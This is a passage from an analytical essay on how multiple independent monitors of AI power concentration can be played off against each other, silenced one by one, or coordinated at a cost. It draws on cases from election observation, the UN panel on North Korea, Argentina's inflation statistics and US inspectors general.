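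An AI company could do much the same with voluntary access. It could let one demanding evaluator and one friendly evaluator examine its internal models, then publicise the friendly evaluator's report. It has less choice about who uses open access, since anyone with satellite images can count the cooling towers on its data centres. A law that gives certain monitors compelled access also removes the company's choice of monitor. In both cases, the company can still choose which report to quote.

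### Why a lenient monitor need not ruin a strict one

*Race to the Bottom?* (Pratt 2018) argues that additional monitors can sometimes raise standards. It models governments that can choose between international bodies with different standards. Each government weighs the benefit of a body's approval against the burden of meeting its standard. The outcome depends on whether a strict body's approval is worth more than a lenient one's.

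To apply this to AI, suppose monitors rate companies' openness from 0 to 100, and each extra point costs a company $1 million. The strict monitor gives a good report for a score of at least 80, and the lenient one for at least 40. Without monitors, a company would choose to be at 60. A good report is worth $30 million to the company, whichever monitor writes it. If only the strict monitor exists, the company will spend $20 million to reach 80. If the lenient monitor exists too, the company will stay at 60, because it can get a good report there without spending more.

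Now suppose investors and governments know which monitor is stricter. A good report from the strict monitor is worth $40 million, and one from the lenient monitor only $10 million. After paying for the improvement, the company gains $20 million by satisfying the strict monitor, compared with $10 million by relying on the lenient one, so it improves even though it has an easier option. Another company that would have chosen 35 finds the strict standard too expensive but will spend $5 million to satisfy the lenient monitor, so the two monitors together achieve more than the strict one would alone.

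The strict monitor's report is worth more because people know its standards are high. Pratt's argument does not depend on there being a lenient monitor, though one might make the contrast more obvious.

Pratt tested the idea with data on elections from 1980 to 2015. When a country gained another organisation that it could invite as an election observer, the quality of its elections rose by about a quarter of a point on an eight-point scale, relative to similar countries that had not. The number of development banks available to a country had no clear effect on its economic policies. Pratt had expected this, because a loan is worth the same whichever bank provides it. The published version, *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes* (2023), keeps the argument but compares election observation with forest carbon offsets instead.

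The effect on elections was small. Pratt counted the organisations a government could invite, not those it did invite or what they reported. Some of the new organisations, such as the CIS, were lenient. The result suggests that more choice did not generally make elections worse, but it cannot show that a lenient observer strengthened a strict one.

Kelley's data suggest something similar. Among the elections she compared, 61% of those with high-quality observers were acceptable, against 49% of those with only low-quality observers and 48% of those with none. The ruling side lost power in 35% of elections with high-quality observers, 15% with only low-quality observers and 12% with none. Kelley counted an organisation as high-quality if it criticised at least half of the highly problematic elections it observed. Part of the difference may come from where these organisations work, since observation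 is most effective in countries that are already becoming more democratic.

Pratt and Morrison et al. can both be right, because Pratt examines how governments behave when they know observers may come, while Morrison et al. examine how the public reacts once observers have reported. Pratt's mechanism also depends on an audience that can tell strict monitors from lenient ones. Morrison et al. cite research finding that few Africans know particular observer missions by name and that many confuse observers with election officials. In a survey in Tunisia, most respondents trusted Arab League observers more than European ones, although the League's members were all autocracies.

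Investors and competition lawyers probably know more about AI monitors than most voters know about election observers. But even specialists would need to see a monitor's past findings to judge how strict it is, and a new monitor has none.

### Definitions, data and bias

Monitors can disagree because they define what they measure differently, because they use different data, or because at least one of them is biased. People can easily accuse an opponent of bias when the disagreement actually comes from different definitions, as political scientists found when they argued about whether democracy is declining around the world.

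V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts to rate each country's political institutions and combines their answers with a statistical model. Its *Democracy Report 2024* concluded that the average person had no more democracy in 2023 than in 1985. But if every country counts equally, the world had only fallen back to its 1998 level. The 13-year difference comes entirely from whether the average is weighted by population. Democracy has declined in some very populous countries, such as India, which count for far more in a weighted average.

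Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). Ratings of this kind depend on experts' judgement, and Little and Meng worried that experts might have become more pessimistic as they heard more about threats to democracy. They looked instead at facts that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and their share of the vote. These showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng did not claim this proved democracy was healthy, since it could have been deteriorating in ways that only an expert would notice.

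Members of the V-Dem team, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that Little and Meng's indicators cover only part of what democracy means. A government can take over television stations and pressure judges and still lose an occasional election. The team also looked for signs that their experts had become more pessimistic and found little evidence that this explained the decline.

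The dispute therefore involves both definitions and data. If democracy mainly means that governments can lose elections, election results are good evidence. If it also includes free media and independent courts, somebody has to judge how free and independent they are. A broad definition leaves more room for mistaken judgements, but a narrow one can exclude the changes that people worry about.

A monitor of AI power would face the same choice. It could count chips and contracts, but a company might gain power over a ministry without buying more chips. Or it could ask experts how much influence the company has, but then it would have to defend their answers against critics who said frightening news had affected them. Two monitors that chose differently could disagree for years without either making a mistake.

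When monitors use the same method but reach different conclusions, bias is a more likely explanation. E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion* reports that CIS election observers usually claim to use the same methods as the OSCE. That makes it harder to attribute their friendlier verdicts to different definitions.

A repeated difference in one direction doesn't prove bias. One monitor of computing power might count only chips that are already running, while another also counts chips that companies have ordered. The first will report lower figures for every growing company. A more suspicious pattern would be if the two monitors agreed about nine companies but the first reported 30% less for the tenth, its main funder. Checking for bias therefore requires results for many companies and a clear description of each monitor's method.

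### How far behind are open models?

AI monitors have already published seemingly contradictory estimates. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The length of the gap matters for AI power concentration because a short gap means the leading companies cannot keep a capability to themselves for long.

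The two estimates overlap, since four months is the lower end of the Institute's range. Even if the gap on cyber tasks is seven months, Epoch AI could still be right about models in general. Suppose an open model released in September answers general questions as well as the best closed model from May, but is only as good at hacking as the best closed model from February. It is four months behind on general questions and seven months behind on hacking. An average over many skills will hide the larger gap if open models lag less on the other skills.

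The estimates also have different dates. If a company released a much better closed model in June, the gap could have widened after Epoch AI's estimate. The result can also depend on whether a monitor compares the best open and closed models or typical ones. Neither estimate covers unreleased models.

A company with closed models could use both figures. If a competition authority accused it of dominating the market, it could quote four months as evidence that others soon catch up. When bidding for an exclusive contract to defend government networks, it could quote seven months to argue that no open model was good enough. A minister who wanted to restrict open models could warn that dangerous skills spread within four months, and one who opposed restrictions could say that defenders have seven months to prepare. All four statements would be based on real estimates, but none would be an honest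 account of the evidence unless it included the tasks and dates involved.

A single average of the figures, say five months, would describe neither models in general nor cyber tasks, and it would hide the possibility that open models are further behind on the skills that matter most for attacks.

### What a reader can learn from disagreement

A second finding should change a reader's mind more when the monitor that made it is more accurate. The single monitor in the earlier example of 1,000 checks misses 20% of real concentrations and raises false alarms 5% of the time. When it reports a concentration, the chance that the concentration is real rises from 5% to about 46%. The table shows how a second monitor's finding changes that figure if the two monitors make independent errors.

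| The second monitor | Chance that the concentration is real |
|---|---|
| Is equally reliable and also reports a concentration | 93% |
| Is equally reliable and finds nothing | 15% |
| Never reports a concentration, whatever the evidence | 46% |

A lenient monitor that approves of everybody adds no information. But readers who mistake it for a reliable one will put the chance that the company is guilty at 15% instead of 46%, which removes two thirds of the suspicion. A split verdict can therefore protect a guilty company even if nobody has refuted the evidence against it.

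Even when both monitors are reliable, a disagreement can warrant follow-up. A 15% chance is still three times as high as before anyone looked, which would probably justify asking the company for more documents.

When election observers disagreed, the harshest report was usually the most credible. Kelley found many cases in which observers were too lenient, but no evidence that any had invented fraud. However, Morrison and colleagues note that critics accused the Organization of American States of condemning Bolivia's 2019 election too hastily, based on faulty data analysis.

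Applying the same rule to AI would be risky. Election observers usually need an invitation from the government they judge, which gives them a reason to be lenient. An AI monitor might depend on the watched company for access, but it might also depend on a rival that wants the company to look dangerous, or on donors who give more when the news is alarming. Before trusting the harsher report, readers should ask who would gain from overstating or understating the danger.

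They can also ask how the monitor became involved. If a company turned down two stricter evaluators before choosing one, a favorable report from that evaluator is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A critical report from the same evaluator would be much stronger evidence of a problem, since the company presumably expected a better result.

A supporter of a single official monitor could reply that few people will go to this much trouble. Busy legislators want one figure they can use, and a company will find it harder to play monitors off against each other if the law recognises only one. This helps when the evidence is good and the official monitor is honest, because a lenient rival can't undermine a sound report as easily.

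Making one body official doesn't make its evidence clearer. Its analysts may disagree about definitions and data as strongly as separate monitors would, and readers might never find out unless the body has to publish dissenting views. *Blaming the Refs*, a draft paper on election observation, describes how governments respond to criticism by citing a friendly monitor or by attacking the credibility of the critical one. A company or government can use the second tactic just as effectively when there is only one monitor. Unless the law forbids anyone else to publish, a company can also still pay for a rival report.

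If only one monitor remains, it might also be one of the more cautious ones. Kelley found that small non-governmental organisations were more likely to criticise elections freely than large regional organisations of governments, although the large ones had more resources and leverage. Suppose half of an official monitor's analysts think a company controls 20% of the world's computing power, and the other half think it controls 40%. If the director publishes only the 20% estimate to avoid a quarrel with the government, the company has no public disagreement to exploit, but the public doesn't learn that its share might be twice as large.

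## Can the authorities silence several monitors one at a time?

A monitor that publishes too cautious a figure can correct it next year, but only if it is still open and its staff can speak freely. Governments that dislike a finding have sometimes closed the body that published it, replaced its staff, or punished private researchers who contradicted it. Adding monitors protects against this only if each one adds to the effort the authorities need to silence them all. That depends on whether a single decision can stop them all, and on whether the others object when one is attacked.

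### How Russia closed the UN panel on North Korea

The United Nations Security Council imposed an arms embargo on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. In 2009 it created a Panel of Experts to investigate who was breaking the sanctions. The UN secretary-general appointed the panel's eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The panel reported to a committee of the Council and could not punish anyone, so it was a nearly pure example of a single official monitor.

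On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. China abstained and the other 13 Security Council members voted in favour (Security Council Report, *May 2024 Monthly Forecast*, 2024).

By then the panel was also investigating Russia. The governments that later set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), accuse Russia of closing the panel to escape scrutiny. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) points out that the panel had begun to investigate North Korean arms shipments to Russia. These governments are not neutral, since all of them had imposed sanctions on Russia over its war in Ukraine, but the timing supports their accusation. The panel's last report covered the shipments. In April 2024, during the panel's final weeks, three of its experts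 travelled to Ukraine and concluded that a missile that had hit the city of Kharkiv was North Korean.

The need for renewal mattered as much as the veto. If the mandate had been permanent, Russia would have needed a new resolution to abolish the panel, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed it. Because the mandate lasted only a year, Russia just had to block its renewal. The United States and China, which produce most of the leading AI models, could each close an AI monitor the same way if it depended on the Security Council for renewal.

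### What the replacement gained and lost

Eleven governments announced the panel's successor, the MSMT, on 16 October 2024, five and a half months after the panel closed. The MSMT's steering committee first met in February 2025, and the MSMT published its first report on 29 May, nearly 15 months after the panel's final report.

Some monitoring continued in the meantime. Conflict Armament Research, a private organisation based in Britain, had already identified the Kharkiv missile as North Korean, and in August 2024 it examined the remains of four more missiles in Ukraine. Parts of one carried the number 113, which probably stands for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. The organisation provided a backup for only one part of the panel's work.

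| | UN panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Security Council resolution, renewed each year | Joint statement by 11 governments |
| Membership | Eight experts, including a Russian and a Chinese | The United States and Canada; Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands; Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand |
| Standing of its requests to other countries | Backed by the Council | Voluntary |
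| Output | 20 reports between 2010 and 2024 | Three reports by September 2026, each on one subject |

The sanctions still bind every UN member, so the MSMT judges countries by the same rules as the panel did, but it has less authority to question them. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) predicted that neutral governments would tend to ignore the team's requests, while multinational companies would take them more seriously because they fear American sanctions. RUSI's *Former UN Expert Group* (2024) reports that Aaron Arnold, a former member of the panel, also expected many countries to doubt the team's legitimacy. Some Security Council members do appear to think it lacks the authority of a body with a UN mandate, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

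The team relies mainly on what its members choose to share, along with open sources. Many claims in its first report come from "an MSMT participating state", which readers can't identify or question. One such state put North Korea's deliveries to Russia in 2024 at up to 9 million rounds of ammunition. The Open Source Centre, a research group, used public evidence to estimate 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The state's figure is higher even though it covers a shorter period. The two counts may include different kinds of ammunition, but outsiders have no way to check the state's figure.

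On the other hand, Russia and China can no longer censor the findings. 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) describes how their experts on the old panel could block the publication of individual investigations and weaken analysis that their governments disliked. The governments being monitored had therefore partly captured the panel before one of them closed it. But removing the Russian and Chinese experts also removed useful critics, because a finding they had accepted was harder to dismiss as Western propaganda.

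MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), gives some idea of how the team uses its new freedom. It estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and accuses the Russian government of using student visas to disguise them. Before publishing, the team warned 35 countries and invited them to respond, and it included any substantial new information they sent. Accused governments therefore had a chance to correct mistakes but no veto. The top estimate is almost three times the bottom one, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) reported only the top one, as "around 100,000".

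The team's members can impose their own sanctions based on its findings. In late October 2026 the 11 governments and the European Union cited the team's work and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the members still want the old monitor back. Their September statement, in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), urges the Security Council to restore the panel with its former strength and structure.

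No single country can end the MSMT with a veto. If one of its eleven members left, the others could continue, though without the United States they would probably lose much of their intelligence. Each government might still have reasons to leave something out. 38 North warned that members might go easy on China to protect trade, or on Russia to protect peace talks over Ukraine.

### Argentina's takeover of its statistics office

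Argentina's government didn't close its official monitor. It kept the statistics office, INDEC, and changed the people who ran it.

Argentina's inflation had passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls had failed to contain it. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) reports that official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while surveys found that by December people expected inflation of 30%. INDEC still published a figure every month, but few economists believed it.

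Economists and private firms began tracking prices themselves, usually for small baskets of goods. Some provincial governments also published estimates that contradicted the official ones. The national government objected, sometimes reasonably, that these samples were small and unrepresentative.

Alberto Cavallo, an economist then working on a doctorate at Harvard, avoided that problem by collecting prices from supermarket websites. In March 2008 he launched a website that published daily inflation figures. His later study used prices gathered between October 2007 and March 2011 by the Billion Prices Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Every day, software visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket and recorded the price of every product for sale.

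For each category, such as milk, Cavallo calculated the geometric mean of the day's price changes. If one brand rises by 10% and another by 21%, the category rises by √(1.10 × 1.21) − 1, or about 15.4%. He linked the daily changes into a continuous index and combined the categories:

supermarket index = sum of (category's official weight ÷ total weight) × category index.

He used the weights from the official price index, so that any difference between his results and INDEC's would come mostly from the prices. He tried the same approach in four other countries to check whether online prices generally rise faster than prices in shops. In Chile it gave average inflation of 3.00% a year, against an official 3.19%, and in Venezuela 27.43% against 29.38%. Brazil and Colombia also matched closely. In Argentina it gave 20.14%, against an official 8.38%. Over the whole period Argentina's online index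 more than doubled, while the official index for the same kinds of goods rose by 35%.

Cavallo looked for innocent explanations. A second supermarket gave similar results, as did an index made up only of goods under price controls. He also copied the official basket of 45 basic foods and found that its price had risen by 91%, not the official 31%. He could best reproduce the official index by taking a third of the online inflation rate. He suspected that officials were changing the final total, which only a handful of people saw, because altering thousands of individual prices would have involved many more people.

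The false figures also distorted other statistics. INDEC reported that 2.5% of the population lived in extreme poverty in early 2011, but the share was 6.69% when calculated with Cavallo's food prices.

### Fines, threats and an index from Congress

In 2011 the government's domestic trade department, under Guillermo Moreno, used a law against misleading advertising to fine the private estimators the maximum of 500,000 pesos each (about $125,000). Euromoney's *Argentine government cracks down on economic consultancies* reports fines against eight firms. The department also fined Graciela Bevacqua, who had run the official price index at INDEC before the takeover. The official reason, according to Index on Censorship, was that the estimates lacked "scientific rigour".

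INDEC helped make that case. The department accepted no evidence except its own reports on the firms' methods, according to Marval, O'Farrell & Mairal's *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013). Marval, a law firm, defended one of the organisations in court, so it had a side in the dispute. If its account is right, INDEC, the captured monitor, was judging its rivals. A government that controlled the only official monitor of AI power could likewise use it to certify that independent estimates were misleading.

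Several economists promised to resist, according to a Reuters report in Stabroek News. Notife's *Moreno pide cárcel para consultores que divulgan su inflación* reports that none of the firms had paid their fines when the government threatened them with jail through the state news agency. Bevacqua replied that she would continue unless a judge stopped her. But Cavallo reports that most independent economists eventually gave in and stopped publishing their own estimates. Seven provinces also announced that they would stop. They hadn't faced the fines, but they depended heavily on money from the national government.

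Opposition members of Congress then began collecting estimates from several private firms and publishing the average every month, which MercoPress (2011) describes as a way to avoid the fines. Argentina's constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in office, and publishing an average meant that no firm had to put its name to a number. The average drew on about half a dozen firms in 2011 and nine by the end of 2012.

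| Period | Official inflation | Independent inflation figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 to March 2011, yearly average | 8.38% | 20.14% (Cavallo, supermarket goods) |
| Mid-2011, annual rate | 9.7% | About 25% (the consultancy Orlando Ferreres) |
| 2012 | 10.8% | 25.6% (Congress index) |
| 2013 | 10.9% | 28.38% (Congress index) |
| 2014 | 23.9% | 38.5% (Congress index) |

The Congress figures come from MercoPress' *Argentina's inflation in 2012 climbed to 25.6% according to private agencies* (2013) and *Argentine annual inflation* (2014), and from Notife's *Para las consultoras, la inflación anual de 2014 fue del 38,5%*. The rows use different baskets of goods, so they don't form a single series. The official figure jumped in 2014 because the government had introduced a new index, after the International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina over its data in 2013. The independent estimates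 had already been available for years. They probably helped outsiders see the problem, but the government made even a partial correction only after a powerful institution put pressure on it.

The Congress index had many sources but collected no prices of its own, so it depended on the firms. If they had stopped collecting data, the legislators would have had nothing to average. Cavallo's index didn't have this weakness. *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) notes that being able to collect prices from outside the country proved particularly useful once the fines began. The government had organised boycotts of stores that raised prices, so it could still have pressed the supermarkets to remove prices from their websites, but Cavallo doesn't report that it tried.

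An appeals court cancelled the fines in seven cases, but only in May 2013, about two years after they were imposed. Six of the rulings found that the law covered advertising and that a report on prices was not advertising. In the seventh case, the department had fined a firm for withholding information that the firm had provided. The judges did not decide whether the fines violated free speech, which left open whether Congress could pass a new law aimed directly at independent estimates. The appeals court refused the government's request to take one of the cases to the Supreme Court, according to El Cronista's *Causa contra consultoras rechazan pedido del gobierno de llevar el caso*, though the government could still petition the Supreme Court directly.

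The manipulation ended in December 2015, when a new government took office. It put Jorge Todesca, whose firm had been among those fined, in charge of INDEC. Years later, judges gave Moreno a suspended three-year prison sentence for manipulating the statistics and banned him from public office for six years. La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos* reports that a higher court upheld both penalties.

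The country had the least public information just after the honest side won. The legislators stopped publishing their index around the change of government, and INDEC dropped its own before releasing the November figure, according to Notife's *IPC Congreso*. Unions and employers were about to discuss wages without a national price index. Cavallo's website, *Inflación Verdadera*, continued until February 2018, according to the site. A monitor that depends on the political opposition may close when the opposition wins, even if people still need it.

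Independent figures therefore survived almost nine years of pressure, but Argentina was a favourable case because anyone can look up the price of milk. If a government silenced monitors at home, foreign researchers could keep estimating the size of data centres from satellite images. They couldn't use those images to find out which officials had access to an unreleased model.

### An illustration with five monitors

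This example uses invented numbers to show how much it matters whether monitors defend each other. Suppose a government silences five monitors one at a time. Silencing each one causes the government 1 unit of political trouble, plus 1 for every other monitor that protests. Monitors that have already been silenced can't protest.

If the others always protest, the first monitor costs 5, the next 4, and so on:

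5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15.

If nobody protests, silencing each monitor costs 1, and silencing all five costs 5. Silencing n monitors costs n(n + 1) ÷ 2 when all of them protest and n when none do. For ten monitors, the totals are 55 and 10.

The trouble caused by silencing the first monitor may matter more than the total caused by silencing them all. Suppose the government can tolerate no more than 4 units of trouble at a time. It won't touch five monitors that defend each other, because silencing the first would cause 5 units. But if one of them closes for lack of money, silencing the next would cause only 4, and the government could then silence all the rest one at a time. A network that has been safe for years could become vulnerable after losing one member.

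Protest is also less effective if only some monitors take part. Suppose three are outspoken and two always stay quiet. If the government starts with the quiet ones, the total cost is 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 14. If it starts with the outspoken ones, the total is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. The government therefore has the most reason to start with the monitors most willing to defend others.

Suppose parliament can ban all unofficial estimates at a fixed cost of 10. The government will prefer this law to silencing five united monitors, which would cost 15, but it will still prefer to silence five quiet ones one at a time for 5. Adding five more monitors in the same country doesn't raise the cost of the law. But if two of the original five are abroad, the law silences only three, and the government needs another country's help to stop the other two.

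Argentina's advertising law worked somewhat like this, letting one department punish many firms on the same grounds, but it didn't reach legislators or researchers at MIT. The Security Council veto was even simpler because there was only one UN panel to close.

In the illustration, protest always hurts the government, but Argentina's economists protested without preventing the fines. The illustration also leaves out what a monitor risks by protesting. A group that relies on a company for voluntary access may stay quiet when the company punishes another monitor, hoping that others will object. If they all reason this way, nobody protests, and the government loses 5 instead of 15.

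### Seventeen inspectors general in one night

A government can also dismiss many monitors at once. American federal departments have inspectors general, who investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside them. On the night of 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but he gave neither.

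Hannibal Ware, who chaired the council that represents the inspectors general and was among those the White House had just dismissed, replied that the dismissals were not legally sufficient. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the president had broken the law. She declined to give them their jobs back, partly because the president could have dismissed them again with the required 30 days' notice.

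These inspectors could be outspoken, and a law protected them on paper. But they all answered to a president who could remove them, so they were not a polycentric network. They also watched different departments, so one could not easily take over another's investigations. Their offices stayed open under acting heads, so reporting did not stop completely, but the acting heads could see that they might be removed too if they angered the president.

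The inspector general for the US Agency for International Development kept his job that night, but the White House dismissed him on 11 February, the day after his office warned that staff cuts had left the agency barely able to oversee $8.2 billion in unspent aid.

The inspectors general also shared some infrastructure. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from their council, and the website where many of them publish reports temporarily went offline. Having 70 offices write separate reports gives little protection if one budget decision can take down the site where people read them.

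### Visa bans and subpoenas

Monitors in other countries are harder to dismiss, but a government can still bar them from entry. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over their work on online platforms. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped create the EU's platform rules. The other four led organisations that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation: the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the Global Disinformation Index and the German group HateAid, two of whose leaders were barred. The State Department accused the five of pressuring American companies to censor Americans. They denied this, and the European Commission and the French and German governments objected to the bans.

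The bans could not stop HateAid from working in Berlin. Imran Ahmed, who leads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was much more exposed because he lived in the United States with his American wife and child. He sued, and on 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The Germans were considerably safer because they were outside the government's territory, even though it was just as hostile to them.

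Cavallo could carry on from abroad because he didn't need anyone to give him access, but an AI monitor that relied on voluntary access to American companies would benefit less from working abroad. A visa ban would have kept a foreign team out of OpenAI's offices, where METR's investigators read the agents' records. A ban could also separate the monitor from American donors and colleagues, and make other researchers wary of joining it.

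Companies can use the courts to pressure monitors too. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who was trying to stop its conversion into a more conventional business. OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised its plans, including several AI watchdogs.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group with three full-time staff, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI. He said it asked for his private messages about a Californian AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, said OpenAI wanted records of his contacts with journalists, legislators and former employees about its restructuring. Both men denied that Musk funded their groups and accused OpenAI of trying to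 intimidate its critics.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, however, described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating the groups that opposed it. The brief gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask about Encode's links to Musk, but it is harder to see why that required messages about the Californian bill.

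At first the groups dealt with the subpoenas separately and mostly in private. In October, after the bill had become law, Calvin publicly described his experience. Johnston and others followed, and even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly expressed unease. This roughly fits the illustration, since the subpoenas drew little criticism while each group kept quiet and much more once several spoke. The episode doesn't show that an earlier joint protest would have made OpenAI withdraw the subpoenas.

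A monitor can become unable to work without losing in court. The subpoenas did not stop either group from publishing, but answering one takes lawyers and time, and a group of three people has little of either. Johnston also reported that insurers had become unwilling to cover his organisation.

### What makes a network hard to dismantle

Monitors in different jurisdictions protect each other most when each can gather its own data. METR, Epoch AI and Stanford HAI all work mainly in the United States, so a single American law could restrict all three. A new monitor of computing power in another country would do more to keep monitoring going than a fourth one in California, even if its estimates were slightly less accurate. But if it relied on an American dataset, an American order to stop publishing that dataset could silence it too.

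Separate funders matter because a government or company may be able to silence a monitor by putting pressure on its funder. Argentina's provinces stopped publishing under financial pressure, which did not reach Cavallo because his salary and data came from elsewhere. Five AI monitors in five countries could still depend on one foundation, and all of them could lose their funding if it faced a tax investigation or its board lost interest. Giving each monitor two unrelated donors would reduce that risk.

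The authorities need different methods to silence monitors with different legal forms. Argentina's trade department could fine consultancies but not legislators, and the American president could dismiss inspectors general but not the staff of a university. A network might therefore include a university group, a charity and a body that answers to a legislature. But a university may depend on public research grants, a charity can lose its tax status, and a legislature can cut its monitor's budget.

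Monitors could agree in advance to respond when one of them comes under attack. They might promise to issue a public statement within a week, share legal costs, and take over the silenced monitor's most important estimates. They should agree before anyone knows who will be attacked first, since a monitor that feels safe will be less willing to take risks for others. Journalists did something similar after a car bomb killed the Maltese reporter Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017, when 18 news organisations jointly continued her investigations.

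Such an agreement can look like a conspiracy. OpenAI justified its subpoenas partly by its suspicion that Musk was coordinating its critics, and monitors that defend each other in secret would invite the same suspicion. The monitors could publish the agreement and limit it to protecting each other's right to publish, without requiring anyone to support another monitor's findings. They would also have to decide what counts as an attack. A group that loses a grant because its work is poor shouldn't be able to demand the same support as one that a government has banned.

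One rough test of a network is to count the separate decisions needed to stop every credible estimate of the same thing. One veto was enough to stop them across the UN panel's full range of work. Argentina's government would have had to stop the private firms from collecting price data and also block or discredit Cavallo's index abroad. Several actors would have to give in or fail before estimates of the size of large AI data centres stopped. Where the law doesn't compel access, a single decision by an AI company can still prevent any credible estimate of what happens inside its unreleased models.

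## What does it cost to coordinate several monitors?

Monitors with different funders and home countries are harder to silence, but they all need funding. Running several has four main drawbacks: teams collect the same data, companies answer the same questions more than once, more people hold confidential records that could leak, and the monitors spend time agreeing on definitions. Nobody has measured these drawbacks for monitors of AI power, so the closest figures come from related work.

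### Staff, questions, leaks and meetings

Even summarising other people's research takes a lot of staff. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 people in its secretariat, in addition to a writing team of more than 30. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), from a similar UN project, lists 21 people who supported the panel's 40 members. Some of them probably worked part-time, and neither project has a known public budget.

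Investigating even one company can be expensive. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI took three people and roughly $400,000 worth of AI models. A second team repeating it would need about the same again, as well as people with the right skills, who are scarce. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration, both helped write the Safety Report. If a new monitor hired people like them, the existing projects would lose them.

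A second team can catch the first one's mistakes if neither leaves the hard work to the other, but making a company answer the same question five times is less useful. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies that reviewed their work, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the EU's AI Office sent its first questions to more than 30. There is no known figure for how long the answers took. Suppose each monitor's questionnaire takes a company 200 hours. Five would take 1,000 hours, nearly 3% of a year's work for a firm with 20 employees but about 0.01% for one with 5,000.

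Nobody knows how often AI monitors leak confidential data either. If each monitor had a 2% chance of a leak every year, one monitor would have a 9.6% chance of at least one leak in five years. For five monitors holding the same records, the chance would be

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.397, or 39.7%.

The University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, a small team that helps produce one of the world's temperature records, has experienced both repeated requests and a leak. In July 2009 it received around 60 freedom-of-information requests within a few days, many of them nearly identical. That November somebody broke into a university server and published more than 1,000 emails. Several inquiries cleared the researchers of falsifying data but criticised them for not being open enough. The leak exposed a monitor's own emails rather than a company's secrets, so the case shows only that research groups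 can be easy targets.

The UN panel's work gives a rough idea of how long it takes a group of experts to agree on a text. Its members held over 60 online meetings in three months and a three-day meeting in person. If all 40 members had attended every online meeting, and each had lasted an hour, the online meetings would have taken 2,400 hours, well over a year's work for one person. The panel had to agree on a whole report, not only on definitions, but its members all belonged to the same body, whereas separate monitors would have nobody who could settle an argument by calling a vote.

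### Who can afford to attend

Attending many separate meetings is hardest for those with the least money. A government that joins many overlapping agreements has to pay for travel to each one's meetings and report to each separately. Rich countries can afford this, but poorer ones may have to choose which agreements to take part in. Cihon and colleagues call this "treaty congestion", a term from environmental law, and saw the same problem starting in AI governance, where meetings around the world were already a burden for campaign groups. They rely on earlier studies of environmental treaties and do not measure the cost themselves.

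Having many forums also lets companies choose where to spend their time. According to Cihon and colleagues, leading AI firms sat on the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

There are now even more places to discuss AI. The United Nations lists four summits, several regular conferences, two standards bodies, a network of government safety institutes and an industry forum, among others. It also cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The number of forums can't explain all of these absences, since some of those countries may lack technical staff or an invitation. But adding another forum is unlikely to help a government that can't send anyone to the existing ones.

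A network of monitors should cause less congestion than a set of treaties, because a small country can read five reports without sending anyone to five meetings. It only needs to attend if the monitors meet to decide what to measure, and they could do much of that online or in writing. The UN panel worked mostly online, and its members include experts from Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Online meetings save on flights but still take up the experts' time.

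### Overlap that nobody planned

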